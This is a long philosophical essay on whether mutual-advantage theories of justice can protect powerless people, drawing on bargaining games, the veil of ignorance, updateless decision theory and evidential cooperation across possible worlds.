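A provider who meets an inactive recipient could still cheat by keeping the whole good, which would gain him 0.29. From then on he would be guilty, so nobody would offer him anything, and active recipients would destroy what he produced. He would get something only when he was a provider and met another inactive recipient, so his average would fall from 0.71 to 0.20. With these numbers, he does better to share if the chance of another round is above about 37 per cent.

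Vanderschraaf also considers an unlucky person who meets only inactive recipients when he is a provider. This person still gains from a rule of sharing with everyone if he is inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time. We can reproduce this number by using square roots again and assuming that he is a provider whenever he is active. If he keeps everything he produces and gets nothing while inactive, he averages 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the time he is inactive. If everyone shares, he gets about 0.7071 in every round, which is more than 1 − p when p is above 0.2929.

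The rule can also protect somebody who is always inactive. She never makes an offer, so she never becomes guilty. Providers have to share with her or face the same punishment as anyone else who cheats. Vanderschraaf worries that without the Contribution Requirement, a society might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a system of mutual advantage could not possibly protect the powerless. But Van Schoelandt points out that critics may instead object that such a system does not guarantee them protection, or probably would not provide it. He concedes that mutual advantage theorists can offer no guarantee, so they have to argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. Some critics think justice requires one, because we owe everyone equal basic concern in every relevant situation, not only where a suitable convention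 has developed.

### People who can never contribute

Eriksson accepts that people who take turns being helpless have reason to look after one another. Her objection concerns people who never provide. Sharing with a neighbour who is ill this month supports a scheme that may help us next month. But if we share with someone who will always be inactive, we give up half a good and gain nothing we couldn't get from a scheme that excludes that person.

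Sugden's Mutual Aid Game, which predates Vanderschraaf's game, makes the cost easy to calculate. Sugden based it on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too sick or injured to work, the others took up a collection. In the game, one randomly chosen worker is sick in each period, and the others decide whether to pay. Workers help a sick colleague only if he is in good standing. A worker who refuses to make a required payment loses his good standing until he next makes one.

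Suppose one of ten workers can never pay because of a disability. Each payment costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to a sick worker. Each worker falls sick once every ten periods on average. If the scheme covers everyone, an able worker pays 9 in that time and receives eight payments worth 24 in total. If it leaves out the disabled worker, an able worker pays only 8 and still receives 24.

| Scheme | Net gain for each able worker | Net gain for the disabled worker |
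|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0 | 0 |
| Covers all ten workers | 15 | 27 |
| Leaves out the disabled worker | 16 | 0 |

Sugden shows that a scheme covering everyone can last if it always counts the disabled worker as in good standing and not too many people are in that position. Suppose the disabled worker is sick. An able worker who keeps his money saves 1, but he has a one-in-ten chance of falling sick next period and losing 24. He therefore has good reason to pay as long as the others keep to the rule and the scheme seems likely to continue.

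But the narrower scheme can last just as well, and every able worker prefers it. Eriksson argues that rational egoists choosing rules for their own benefit would have no reason to reject it. They could sustain almost any behaviour with the right punishments, but that doesn't explain why they would agree to punish one another for neglecting someone who brings them no benefit.

The same punishments could even sustain a custom of sharing with a statue. If everyone treated those who left no money at its base as guilty, everyone would have a reason to leave some. Unlike the statue, the disabled worker can be sick, hungry or in pain, but these facts don't help explain why the punishments work. Somebody has to notice his suffering and care about it before proposing the rule that protects him. This also helps explain why Vanderschraaf worries about including too much. If someone can be owed a share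 without contributing, mutual advantage alone gives us no way to decide who is owed one.

Defenders of mutual advantage theories often reply that supposedly powerless people contribute more than we think. Some do, and Eriksson gives the example of Stephen Hawking. She also accepts that disability depends partly on how we arrange society, since a person who cannot climb stairs may manage well in a building with ramps. But on their theory, the able-bodied should pay for the ramps only if they get back more than they spend. The same goes for training and rehabilitation, so the theory will justify including more people, but not all of them.

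Other defenders count less tangible things as contributions. A disabled person might give love to the people who support her, but Eriksson doubts that anyone's survival should depend on making someone else feel loved. That dependence would also give the other person dangerous power over her. She might contribute by obeying the law, but self-interested people would give her something in return only if she could do real damage by breaking it. Leaving others in peace might also count as a contribution. They might then leave her in peace too, but if she cannot work, she also needs them to provide food.

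Vanderschraaf's rule requires only those who can contribute to do so. Most of us will find this fairer than requiring everyone to contribute, but Eriksson argues that it brings in a moral idea that self-interest does not support. Vanderschraaf had similarly accused Gauthier of assuming property rights before the bargain began. Eriksson (2024) returned to the vulnerability objection in a Swedish article and concluded that none of the replies she considered answers it.

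Sugden agrees that aid to people who can never pay is not mutually advantageous, but he is less troubled by this. He describes two ways workers might come to include them. They might start with the rule that everyone who is not sick should pay, and gradually understand it to mean everyone who is able to. Or they might think it inhumane to exclude colleagues who cannot pay through no fault of their own. Once they adopt the wider rule, self-interest will help keep it going.

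Sugden argues that, for Hume, obligations of humanity come from different feelings than obligations of justice but are no weaker. A father's duty to look after his children can be as strict as a duty to repay a debt. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local taxes, and Sugden thinks Hume may have seen this as a way of enforcing an obligation of humanity.

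This is a good defence of Hume, who never claimed that bargaining or mutual advantage was the only source of morality, but it does not help anyone who does make that claim. On Sugden's account, workers include their disabled colleague because they apply a rule beyond the cases that made it useful, or because they care what happens to him. Egoists who reconsidered their rules every year would have a reason to exclude him at the next meeting.

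### Powerful people who care

Some real bargainers care about others as well as themselves. Bostrom points out that those who care about the weak can use their influence to promote norms that protect them, and can spend their own resources on helping when no norm requires it. He also suggests that a faction of the elite may protect ordinary people in return for help against its rivals. Only people with some help to give can get protection this way, but a compassionate ally could argue for protecting even captives.

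In Slate Star Codex's *The Invisible Nation*, Alexander describes how much such allies might achieve in an "Economists' Paradise", where people always keep their agreements and never miss a chance to cooperate for mutual gain. He supposes that ending world hunger would cost $50 billion a year. If half of the billion people in rich countries were willing to give $2 a week, they would raise about $52 billion a year. In our world, each may hold back because one small gift makes so little difference, but in the Economists' Paradise they could all agree to give if enough others did.

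Victims could also bargain for themselves. Suppose the Jocks enjoy bullying the Nerds and don't care whether the Nerds shun them. If an insult gives a Jock 1 unit of pleasure and causes a Nerd 10 units of pain, both would be better off if the Nerd paid the Jock an amount worth between 1 and 10 units to leave him alone. The Nerds might also offer to fix the Jocks' computers. Bullying would then stop whenever it hurt the victim more than it pleased the bully, as a utilitarian would want. Alexander acknowledges that paying bullies sounds repugnant and in real life would encourage more threats. He assumes that in his paradise nobody makes a threat in order to get paid.

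Alexander admits that the bullying may continue if the Nerds have nothing to offer. To fix this, he proposes asking people to sign an agreement before they know whether they will grow up to be Jocks or Nerds, but he then gives up the idea that they bargain from their actual positions.

Relying on allies has another drawback, because caring about someone can weaken a bargainer. Suppose A and B are again dividing 100 doses of painkiller and would settle on 65 for A and 35 for B. A also has a captive, whom he will torment if the talks fail, and B would find this as bad as losing 10 doses. Her disagreement payoff therefore falls from 10 to 0, as it did when A burned down her shed, and A again gets 70 doses. Gauthier saw that fellow-feeling could expose people to exploitation, and here it also gives A a reason to take captives.

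Even when advocacy works, the captive's protection depends on how much powerful people happen to care. Two captives in equal pain could be treated very differently because only one has a kind face or a living mother. Powerful people may also have cruel preferences, and a bargain gives those weight too. The advocates usually object to torture because of what it does to the victims, and would want others to stop it even if they themselves lost interest.

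Bostrom discusses the worry that his view comes too close to saying that the strong may do what they like. He asks whether it would have been permissible to treat friendless, powerless people however we wanted if our society had developed the norm "Might makes right". He suggests that it may not have been, because "permissible", as we use the word, perhaps always refers to the norms we actually have. People in the other society might have a word that sounds the same and plays a similar role, but it would mean something different.

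If so, we can truly say that their treatment of the powerless is wrong, though they can also truly call it "permissible" in their own language. Our using a different word doesn't make their captives any safer. Bostrom wonders what depends on the question. It matters to someone who wants to know whether the people in the other society have overlooked a reason, and an account of how our word gets its meaning doesn't settle that.

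A practical form of the worry came up in a 2026 online debate about AI. One participant argued that the powerful still need other people as workers and soldiers, and that once AI can replace them, most people will have only charity to rely on. He or she did not expect charity to be enough, because powerful people also enjoy dominating others. Another participant pointed out that prisoners and people on welfare survive today even though the state presumably does not need their work. This suggests that protective norms can outlast the need for someone's labour. But the officials who follow those norms still depend on many other people, some of whom have relatives in prison or on welfare, so we cannot infer from these cases what would happen if the officials needed almost nobody.

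### Trustees and reasons outside the contract

Scanlon's contractualism offers the powerless another kind of representative. In *What We Owe to Each Other* he considers beings who can suffer but cannot weigh reasons, such as infants and many animals. They cannot reject a principle themselves, but we can imagine a trustee rejecting it for them. A trustee could reasonably reject a principle that allowed people to torment animals for fun, because the animals would lose far more than the tormentors would gain.

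In a contractarian bargain, a trustee for the captive could use only the bargaining power the captive already has. However well he argued, he could not threaten to withdraw work that the captive cannot do or call on friends that the captive does not have, and the man would still get everything he wanted if the talks broke down. A trustee helps in Scanlon's theory because the man has to justify his actions to the captive, and the force of the captive's complaint depends on how much the captive suffers.

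We could give the trustee some power, such as a veto over any agreement. The captive would then do very well, but we would have to explain why the captive should get such a trustee when the statue gets none. The obvious explanation is that things can go badly for the captive, and we would be relying on that fact before any bargaining began.

Scanlon also considers leaving animals outside the contract. His theory would then cover only what we owe to one another, and our reasons not to torture a deer would come from another part of morality. He thinks an animal's pain gives us a reason to prevent it even if we do not owe this to the animal. According to Sugden, John Rawls similarly warned that we should not expect any account of justice to cover all cases of right and wrong. Hume made room for the weak in much the same way, by appealing to the laws of humanity.

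Limiting the contract like this avoids the awkward search for something the powerless can contribute. Scanlon can easily accept the limit, because he already believes that we have reasons that do not depend on what we want. Gauthier would find it much harder to accept. He could say, as he did in 1979, that he explains only the terms of cooperation, but he would then have to say where Big's reason to spare Little comes from. It cannot come from a bargain, since Big does better without one, or from Big's preferences, since Big does not care what happens to Little.

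## Agreeing before knowing who will have power

Big would probably have agreed to spare Little if neither of them had known which man he was. Philosophers call this a veil of ignorance. People behind the veil choose principles for their society knowing a lot about human life in general, but not who they themselves are. They can be as selfish as Big. But a rule that favours the strong may hurt the person who proposed it, so even a selfish person has to consider what it does to everyone.

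The two best-known versions come from John Harsanyi and John Rawls, who disagreed about what the parties would choose.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem leaves open how much weight each person's welfare should get. His impartial-observer theorem is meant to settle this. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it, the theorem combines expected utility theory with two principles. The first is that one prospect is at least as good as another if and only if a rational and sympathetic observer would like it at least as much, given an equal chance of taking anyone's place. The second is that if she were certain to take one particular person's place, with that person's tastes and other traits, she would rank prospects by how good they are for that person.

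Suppose there are n people, and let u1, u2 and so on stand for how good an outcome is for each of them. The observer has a chance of 1/n of being each person, so her expected utility is

(1/n) × (u1 + u2 + … + un).

This is the average utility, so she prefers the outcome with the highest average. If the number of people stays the same, that outcome also has the highest total.

In the painkiller case, A has a headache and B has severe burns, and each dose does B ten times as much good. If A gets x of the 100 doses, the observer's expected utility is

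½x + ½ × 10(100 − x) = 500 − 4.5x.

The observer therefore wants B to get all the doses. The Nash solution gave B 35 doses however much her burns hurt, but now the intensity of B's pain counts, because the observer might be the one who feels it. The number of doses B could produce alone doesn't affect the observer's choice.

The hundred men would agree too if they didn't know their numbers. In any meeting, each would be as likely to be the weaker man as the stronger. All of them would then want to ban any harm in which the victim loses more than the oppressor gains, which is the same rule Mr. 50 wanted.

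The observer also supplies the common unit missing from Nash's theory, since she has to compare an hour of relief as A with an hour of relief as B. But two observers might compare these differently. *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics* (Mongin, 2001) shows that Harsanyi's argument needs all observers to have the same preferences about being particular people in particular situations. Otherwise each observer has her own formula for adding up utilities. An observer who thought burns were only half as bad as a headache would give every dose to A. Most of us would say she is wrong about burns. If she is, there is a fact about how bad burns are that the choice behind the veil does not create.

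Her attitude to risk matters as well. Suppose we can give two people 5 units of welfare each, or give one of them 10 and the other nothing. An observer who is neutral about risk finds the two options equally good. If her utility is the square root of her welfare, she prefers the equal division, which gives her an expected utility of about 2.2 instead of 1.6. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that such caution leads to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

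Harsanyi's argument leads to utilitarianism only if the observer is neutral about risks to welfare. This neutrality is hard to accept at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling or losing all your welfare is as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Harsanyi's premises imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and neutrality stands out among the possible attitudes because it is symmetrical.

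### The worst position

Harsanyi's observer would forbid the man on the island to torment his captive for slight amusement, but she might allow it if he broadcast it to a thousand viewers. The captive loses 100 units of welfare and each viewer gains 0.2 from the entertainment, so an observer with an equal chance of being any of these people expects to gain about 0.1 units, despite a chance of just under one in a thousand of being the captive.

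In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that the parties would refuse to assign probabilities to being one person or another. They would instead follow a rule called maximin and choose the set of principles whose worst position is best. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. The captive is far worse off during the broadcast than anybody needs to be without it, so the parties would ban it however many people wanted to watch.

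Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday life, where it would be absurd, since the worst that can happen if you cross a road is always worse than the worst that can happen if you don't. In *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) note that he treated it as a rule of thumb for special conditions. One condition is that the parties care very little about anything above the minimum they can be sure of. If that is true, they add, parties who thought they had an equal chance of being anyone would very plausibly choose the same principles, as Rawls acknowledged. He could say that 0.2 is too high a gain from watching the torment, and that with a realistic figure the observer would ban it too. But with enough viewers, she would allow it even if each gained only a tiny amount.

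Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on risk, has defended a position between the two. She keeps a version of the equal-chance assumption but gives more weight to people who rank lower in welfare. She says this avoids Rawls's complaint that utilitarians blur the distinction between persons. Weithman replies in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that her version of the assumption is untenable.

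Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals rather than about how to choose under uncertainty. On this reading, Rawls's veil represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If Moehler is right, we can't use the veil to discover whether the viewers' pleasures may outweigh the captive's agony, because we already take a position on that when we decide whether the parties may use probabilities.

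### The king who knows he is king

Both versions protect the captive from a man who torments him out of boredom, and neither requires the captive to contribute anything. But nobody is actually behind a veil. In the Slate Star Codex post about the hundred men, Alexander says that our universe just has a king who knows he is king and would like to keep oppressing people.

This need not worry Rawls. He is a contractualist, and his veil is a way for people who already want to be fair to work out what fairness requires. Gustafsson and Mogensen quote his candid remark about the original position, which is what he calls the choice behind the veil: "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution."

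Giving the king a selfish reason is harder. He would have agreed to certain terms if he had not known who he was, but he would also have signed Eccentric Ed's contract to tear out his hair if Ed had offered him enough. Some defenders turn to decision theory to explain why only the first of these imaginary agreements matters.

### Paying after a lost coin toss

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a being called Omega that predicts people's decisions reliably and never lies. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else will change if you pay.

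Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

while the policy of refusing was worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you refused to pay. But you hear about it only after you have lost.

A commenter on Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. A lottery company has two tickets left, one of which will win $10,000, and comes to your house to sell you one. You are out, so your friend Bob pays $100 for a ticket on your behalf, and it loses. Many of us would feel that we owed Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But other commenters pointed out that Bob is a friend and that we may want him to do us such favours again, neither of which is true of Omega.

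Two standard theories of choice imply that you should keep your money. In causal decision theory, you choose the act you expect to cause the best outcome, and paying causes only a loss. In evidential decision theory, you choose the act you would be happiest to learn you will choose. You already know that the coin landed tails, so learning that you will pay is just bad news. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* entry, you should pay if you follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. On this theory, you choose the policy that looked best before the toss and stick to it. *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains the reasoning with two universes of equal weight. Your decision affects both, and finding out which one you are in does not change the calculation.

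A modified game makes paying look more sensible. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. People who pay either way always finish with $9,900, while people who care only about the result they can see finish with nothing. This doesn't show that it is irrational to ignore the result that didn't happen, because the people who pay in this version end up richer. In Nesov's version, someone who has lost the toss only gets poorer by paying, and Big is in the same position when he spares Little.

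### Big and Little before the toss

Suppose Big acts on the policy that would have looked best before he knew which man he would be. Let p be the chance, at that point, that he would be the strong one, and let L be how bad it is to burn alive, measured in happy days.

If the policy is restraint, the two men exchange gifts and he gets two happy days whoever he is. If the policy is burning, he gets three happy days as Big and loses L as Little, so on average he gets

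3p − (1 − p)L.

Restraint is the better policy when this is less than 2, which means that

L > (3p − 2)/(1 − p).

| Prior chance of being the strong one | How bad burning must be for restraint to win |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any amount |
| 0.9 | More than 7 happy days |
| 0.99 | More than 97 happy days |
| 0.999 | More than 997 happy days |
| 1 | No amount is enough |

Little's agony made no difference to what Big would do when they bargained from their actual positions, but it can be decisive when they must agree before knowing who will be strong. Burning alive is surely worse than losing 97 happy days, so Big should spare Little even if he had a 99 per cent chance of being the strong one.

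Little does not have to offer anything in return. Suppose the man on the island gains an amount a from tormenting the captive, who loses s. Restraint is the better policy when s/a is greater than p/(1 − p). At p = 0.99, restraint is better if the torment hurts the captive more than 99 times as much as it amuses the man. Mr. 99 had the same threshold. If Mr. 100 chose as he would have wanted to before he knew his number, he would have a reason to sign a ban too, and the hundred men's agreement would no longer collapse, starting with him.

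However, the calculation assumes that the policy Big follows also determines how he would have been treated as Little. Omega's prediction guarantees this link in Nesov's case. Without Omega, Big needs some reason to think that whoever held the power would choose as he does, perhaps because they reason alike.

The argument also fails completely when p is 1. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay about cooperation between agents who never interact, suspects that an all-powerful agent who knows it has no equal would have no interest in such cooperation. The argument gives Big a reason only if he takes seriously a point of view from which he might have been weak.

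### How far back to go

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probabilities of one half in Nesov's calculation come from. They come from Omega, who told you the coin was fair. But nobody has told Big what his chances of being strong were, and he has known that he is strong for as long as he can remember.

He could go back to his childhood, when he was already large for his age, or to his conception, when his parents' size made it likely that he would be strong. He could go back further still and ignore every fact about himself. Suppose that a quick fire is only as bad as losing 50 happy days. Restraint is then the better policy if his prior chance of being strong was below about 98 per cent. He should therefore burn Little if he goes back to his conception and gets 99 per cent, but spare him if he ignores every fact about himself and gets 50 per cent. The instruction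 to choose the policy that looked best beforehand does not specify how far back to go.

A defender might say that Big should go back as far as possible, because any later starting point would let him benefit from luck. But complete ignorance gives him no probabilities of being strong or weak. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone. Mongin considers this one of the problematic steps in the argument and favours letting observers assess the probabilities themselves. Big might then assess them in a way that suits the strong. If we insist on equal chances because anything else would be unfair to Little, we are bringing in fairness from outside the agreement, which a contractualist may do but a contractarian may not.

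*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Stastny 2023) discusses a way to avoid choosing a distant starting point. You can resolve to act in any later situation as you would now want to commit yourself to act. This makes sense for someone who doesn't know what situations lie ahead. Big might adopt this resolution because he will grow old, or because a stronger man may land on the island. But Stastny points out that the resolution gives you no reason to pay in a problem you already faced when you made it. Big already knows that he is stronger than Little, so the resolution comes too late to protect Little.

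The starting point matters even among people who all want to choose updatelessly. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that no rule can settle, for agents with any beliefs, how much their actions should depend on what they learn later. Agents with different priors may therefore settle on different policies and fail to coordinate. Suppose one strong man chooses as if he still had even odds of being strong or weak, and so spares the weak, while another goes back only to his conception and burns them. The first gives up a happy day each time, and the second would have burned him if he had been weak.

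Several commenters on Nesov's post raised a related worry about a being they called No-mega, which never asks for anything but gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If q is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and that of refusing is worth $10,000 × q. Paying is better only if q is below about 33 per cent. We could likewise imagine a being that rewards strong men for being ruthless.

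One commenter replied that once Omega has appeared, you know which being you are dealing with. Another objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to use that knowledge. A better reply is that you can adopt the specific policy of paying when Omega appears. This policy loses money only if No-mega is also watching for it, which is much less likely than Omega appearing alone. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about which strange beings are likely, and we can also ask where that judgement comes from.

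Defenders can fairly say that every theory of decision under uncertainty needs prior probabilities. But we can usually correct a bad prior by looking at the evidence. An updateless agent has agreed in advance not to let certain evidence change its policy, so a bad prior does lasting damage.

### Caring about what did not happen

Even if Big knew that the right prior was one half, he could ask why he should give up a happy day for the sake of a life he isn't living. Stastny suggests that a person might pay Omega because she cares about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads, either because she believes that world really exists or for some other reason. Unlike a resolution, this motive can work for someone who has always been in the situation. But Big is an egoist who cares only about his actual future, so he makes no mistake in reasoning if he refuses.

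Stastny also considers whether you should pay because you might be a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. In that case your payment could earn the real you $10,000. Big might similarly wonder whether somebody is testing him. That would give him a selfish reason to behave, but the reason would be fear of consequences in the world he is actually in, like fear of a hidden policeman.

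There is something perverse about protecting Little this way. Big's calculation includes the pain he would have felt if he had been Little, but gives no separate weight to the pain Little is about to feel. Big would be sparing Little for the sake of an imaginary victim with Big's own interests, rather than for the sake of the real victim in front of him. Gauthier's critics complained that his theory gave the attacker in the alley the wrong kind of reason, and could make the same complaint here.

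The same reasoning can demand that we hurt real people. In the discussion of Nesov's post, one commenter imagined that Omega would have given humanity enormously valuable knowledge if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, and Omega asks you to murder fifteen people. Another, assuming Omega was trustworthy, answered, "I'd murder 15 people, of course". A third objected that you are more likely to have gone mad than to have met such a being. That is good practical advice, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with the murders if you were sane. An obvious explanation is that fifteen people would die and nobody would actually benefit.

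A defender can reply that any policy that does well on average will do badly in some situations, and that we accept this elsewhere. A person who insures her house and never has a fire has paid for protection she never used. But she bought the insurance before she knew whether there would be a fire, whereas Big is deciding after he has learned that he will never need the protection.

It is also unclear whether Big could have been Little. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads. Stastny contrasts this with a version of the mugging in which Omega bets on whether the trillionth digit of π is even. If the digit is even, there is no possible world where it is odd, and Stastny finds it nonsensical to have intrinsic preferences about impossible worlds. Big could certainly have been weaker, but if being Big means having a particular body and history, his being Little may be as impossible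 as the digit being odd.

Critics of the veil similarly point out that nobody existed before birth, waiting to find out whether he would be a king or a servant, so nobody could have made the agreement. Defenders usually answer that we don't have to take the story literally. When we ask what we would want if we might be anyone, we are trying to imagine how each life would feel to the person living it, with that person's own desires. This is a sensible use of the veil, but it requires that how Little's life feels to Little should matter to Big, even if Big never had any chance of being Little.

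We also have to decide whose lives to imagine. The man on the island might accept the veil but claim that he could only have been another member of his own family, or another free man. Then the captive gets nothing. If we include everyone who can suffer, the captive counts, and so do hens. Even including the statue that received a share under the custom of giving it money would not change the choice, because a statue experiences nothing and we have no reason to protect ourselves against becoming one. This is an advantage over Vanderschraaf's theory. But the veil has this advantage because things can go well or badly only for beings with a welfare of their own, which is a premise utilitarians start from.

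### Generations behind the veil

People who are not yet born can't bargain with us, and it is unclear whether they can join us behind the veil either, because the principles we choose affect which people will exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen propose using evidential decision theory to solve this problem.

Suppose the first generation can consume everything and leave no descendants, which gives each member a welfare of 5. If it saves instead, each member has only 1, but there will be a second generation of the same size whose members have 13 each. The parties choose between these policies from behind the veil. If they think their choice *causes* the policy, they can reason that the second generation exists only if they choose to save, while they themselves already exist whatever they choose. They conclude that they must be the first generation, so they choose to consume everything.

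Earlier philosophers had tried to avoid results like this. We could let merely possible people join the choice, but they would have to compare existing with never existing, and it is doubtful that that comparison makes sense. Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that trustees would not help, because a trustee who can represent only people who exist could work out that she represents the first generation.

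Jane English and Rawls proposed that the parties must choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This gives later generations a reason to favour saving, but the first generation has no predecessors, so the rule does not stop it from consuming everything. Another problem is that each of us exists only because our ancestors acted as they did, so if we are glad to be alive, we may want them to have saved exactly as they did, however unjust that was.

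Gustafsson and Mogensen instead have the parties believe that agreeing on a principle is evidence about which principle their society follows, but doesn't cause it to follow that principle. The parties then choose the principle they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. They can no longer infer that they belong to the first generation, because they don't think their choice affects who exists. If they choose not to save, they learn that they probably belong to the first generation and have a welfare of 5. If they choose to save, they may belong to either generation, and their expected welfare is (1 + 13)/2, or 7. So even selfish parties choose to save.

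This also works if the parties know that they all belong to the same generation but not which one. Rawls assumed that everyone complies with just principles, in the past as well as the future, so a choice to save is evidence that earlier generations left more. The parties can't change what their ancestors did, so if they followed causal decision theory, they would have no reason to prefer one principle to another. They also know that they exist whatever they choose, so they have no special reason to favor the savings that happened to lead to their birth.

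The parties still have to decide how to treat generations that may never exist. Suppose that when the first generation saves, the second will exist only if a coin lands heads. Not saving is still worth 5, but Gustafsson and Mogensen describe three ways to value saving.

| How the parties work out their chances | Calculation | Value of saving |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation that might exist is equally likely | (1 + 13)/2 | 7 |
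| Each position they might occupy is equally likely | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 | 5 |
| The coin is fair, and each generation that then exists is equally likely | ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 | 4 |

The first method favours saving and the third opposes it. The first would also give people with a tiny chance of existing as much weight as people who are certain to exist, so the distant future would far outweigh the present.

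Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the first two methods because they lead to bad plans when one choice follows another. In one of their examples, the first generation can accept an even chance of 2 or 10, or take a path that leads to 11 if a chance event goes one way and to a second choice if it goes the other. In the second choice, they can have 3 and no descendants, or have 7 and create a second generation with only 1. Parties who use the first method know that they would create the second generation, because the average of 7 and 1 is 4, which is more than 3. The whole path is then worth only 5 to them, so they choose the even chance of 2 or 10, which is worth 6. But if they had planned to take the path and leave no descendants, they would have received 3 or 11. That is better by one unit however the chance event turns out, and nobody else exists in either case.

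The second method fails in a similar example, but the third does not. The parties should therefore maximise the expected average welfare of the people who actually come to exist, a principle called ex post average utilitarianism.

Average utilitarianism has well-known problems of its own. Suppose everyone alive is in agony, with a welfare of −100. Creating another person who suffers slightly less, at −90, raises the average, even though it only adds another victim. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that selfish parties behind the veil have no reason to be troubled by such moral intuitions. A party who is certain to exist would welcome a chance of being the person at −90. But they admit that the objections may still count against deriving justice from a selfish choice behind a veil, and the new victim's agony is a good reason to think the objections do.

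Their proposal shows how people who want to be fair to later generations could use the veil without contradicting themselves. But it doesn't give a selfish generation outside the veil the same reason to save. We already know roughly what our ancestors left us, so deciding to save for our descendants wouldn't give us reason to think we had inherited more.

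## Cooperation with agents in other possible worlds

Big had no selfish reason to give up a happy day for the sake of a life he wasn't living. He might have one if he believed that other agents really exist, that some are stronger than he is, and that they reason as he does. Some decision theorists think such agents can cooperate without meeting or communicating. If they are right, even an agent with no rivals nearby may have reason to limit what it does to the weak.

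### Choosing alongside people who think like you

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people who care only about their own winnings get the same letter, and each must answer C or D without talking to the others. Answering C adds $2 to each of the others' winnings, and answering D adds $5 to the player's own. They learn from the letter that they all think about problems like this in similar ways.

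Answering D earns you $5 more than answering C, whatever the others answer. But each person gets $5 if everyone answers D, and $38 (19 × $2) if everyone answers C. A causal decision theorist answers D because her letter cannot change what the other nineteen write. An evidential decision theorist answers C because, if the others think as she does, her answering C is evidence that many of them will too. Hofstadter called this way of cooperating superrationality.

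The case for answering C is strongest when the others are exact copies of you, because you will all give the same answer and each get either $38 or $5. It weakens as the others become less like you. When Hofstadter tried a game of this kind on friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated, including one who said he didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

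Knowing too much about the other players also weakens the case for cooperating. Suppose a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting these games tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen will answer D. You would learn almost nothing new about their answers from your own, so you may as well answer D. If everybody hears a similar prediction and reasons the same way, the prediction comes true. Oesterheld proposes choosing updatelessly and answering C anyway.

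Nobody can get the benefits of the argument while exempting himself. A player named Dennis would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But if he reasons his way to that rule, he has evidence that a player named Dana is using the same reasoning to exempt herself. A powerful agent that exempts itself from a rule should likewise expect similar agents to exempt themselves.

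Critics object that evidential reasoning gives bad medical advice. Suppose a gene makes people want to chew gum and also gives them deadly throat abscesses, while chewing gum protects them a little. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Everyone is better off chewing, but wanting to chew suggests that a person has the gene, so an evidential decision theorist seems to have a reason to give up gum. Oesterheld replies that someone who decides on the basis of these statistics, and not on a craving, learns little about her genes from her decision. The gene also affects people's choices by causing them, whereas two copies choose alike because they reason the same way. On several decision theories, we should therefore chew the gum and still cooperate with our copies.

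### Worlds that exist and worlds that might have

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices provide, and we can reward or punish them. But space may be infinite, new universes may keep forming, or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may be true. If any of these theories is right, there are probably enormous numbers of agents whom we can never affect, and some of them think as we do. Oesterheld called cooperation with them multiverse-wide superrationality. CLR's *Overview*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of work on the subject, uses the newer name, evidential cooperation in large worlds.

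On these theories, the other worlds are as real as ours. The world in which Omega's coin landed heads could have existed but doesn't, so if you pay Omega after losing the toss, nobody anywhere gets $10,000. If you help a distant agent's cause and a similar agent helps yours, somebody real benefits, although you will never see it.

Modal realists think every possible world exists in the same way ours does. If they are right, there are plenty of agents to cooperate with, but this would also undermine the reason for cooperating. Oesterheld points out that if everything that can happen does happen in some world whatever we do, it is hard to see how any action could be better than another.

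Even if the other worlds are real, an agent gains from this kind of cooperation only if it cares what happens in them. Big wants happy days for himself, which no distant civilisation can give him, and the man on the island wants only to be amused. Neither has a reason to cooperate. The argument can apply only to powerful agents with wider concerns, such as wanting less suffering or more art, wherever it happens.

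### A compromise without a meeting

Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left in your part of the universe. You can either reduce it slightly further, which you value at 1 unit, or create a happy society full of art and science, which distant agents with other goals would value at 100 units. Somewhere else, an agent who cares mainly about art has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting. Lonely people and wild animals are suffering there, and she could help them without making her world much less interesting. If she reasons as you do, your decision to create the society is evidence that she will relieve the suffering.

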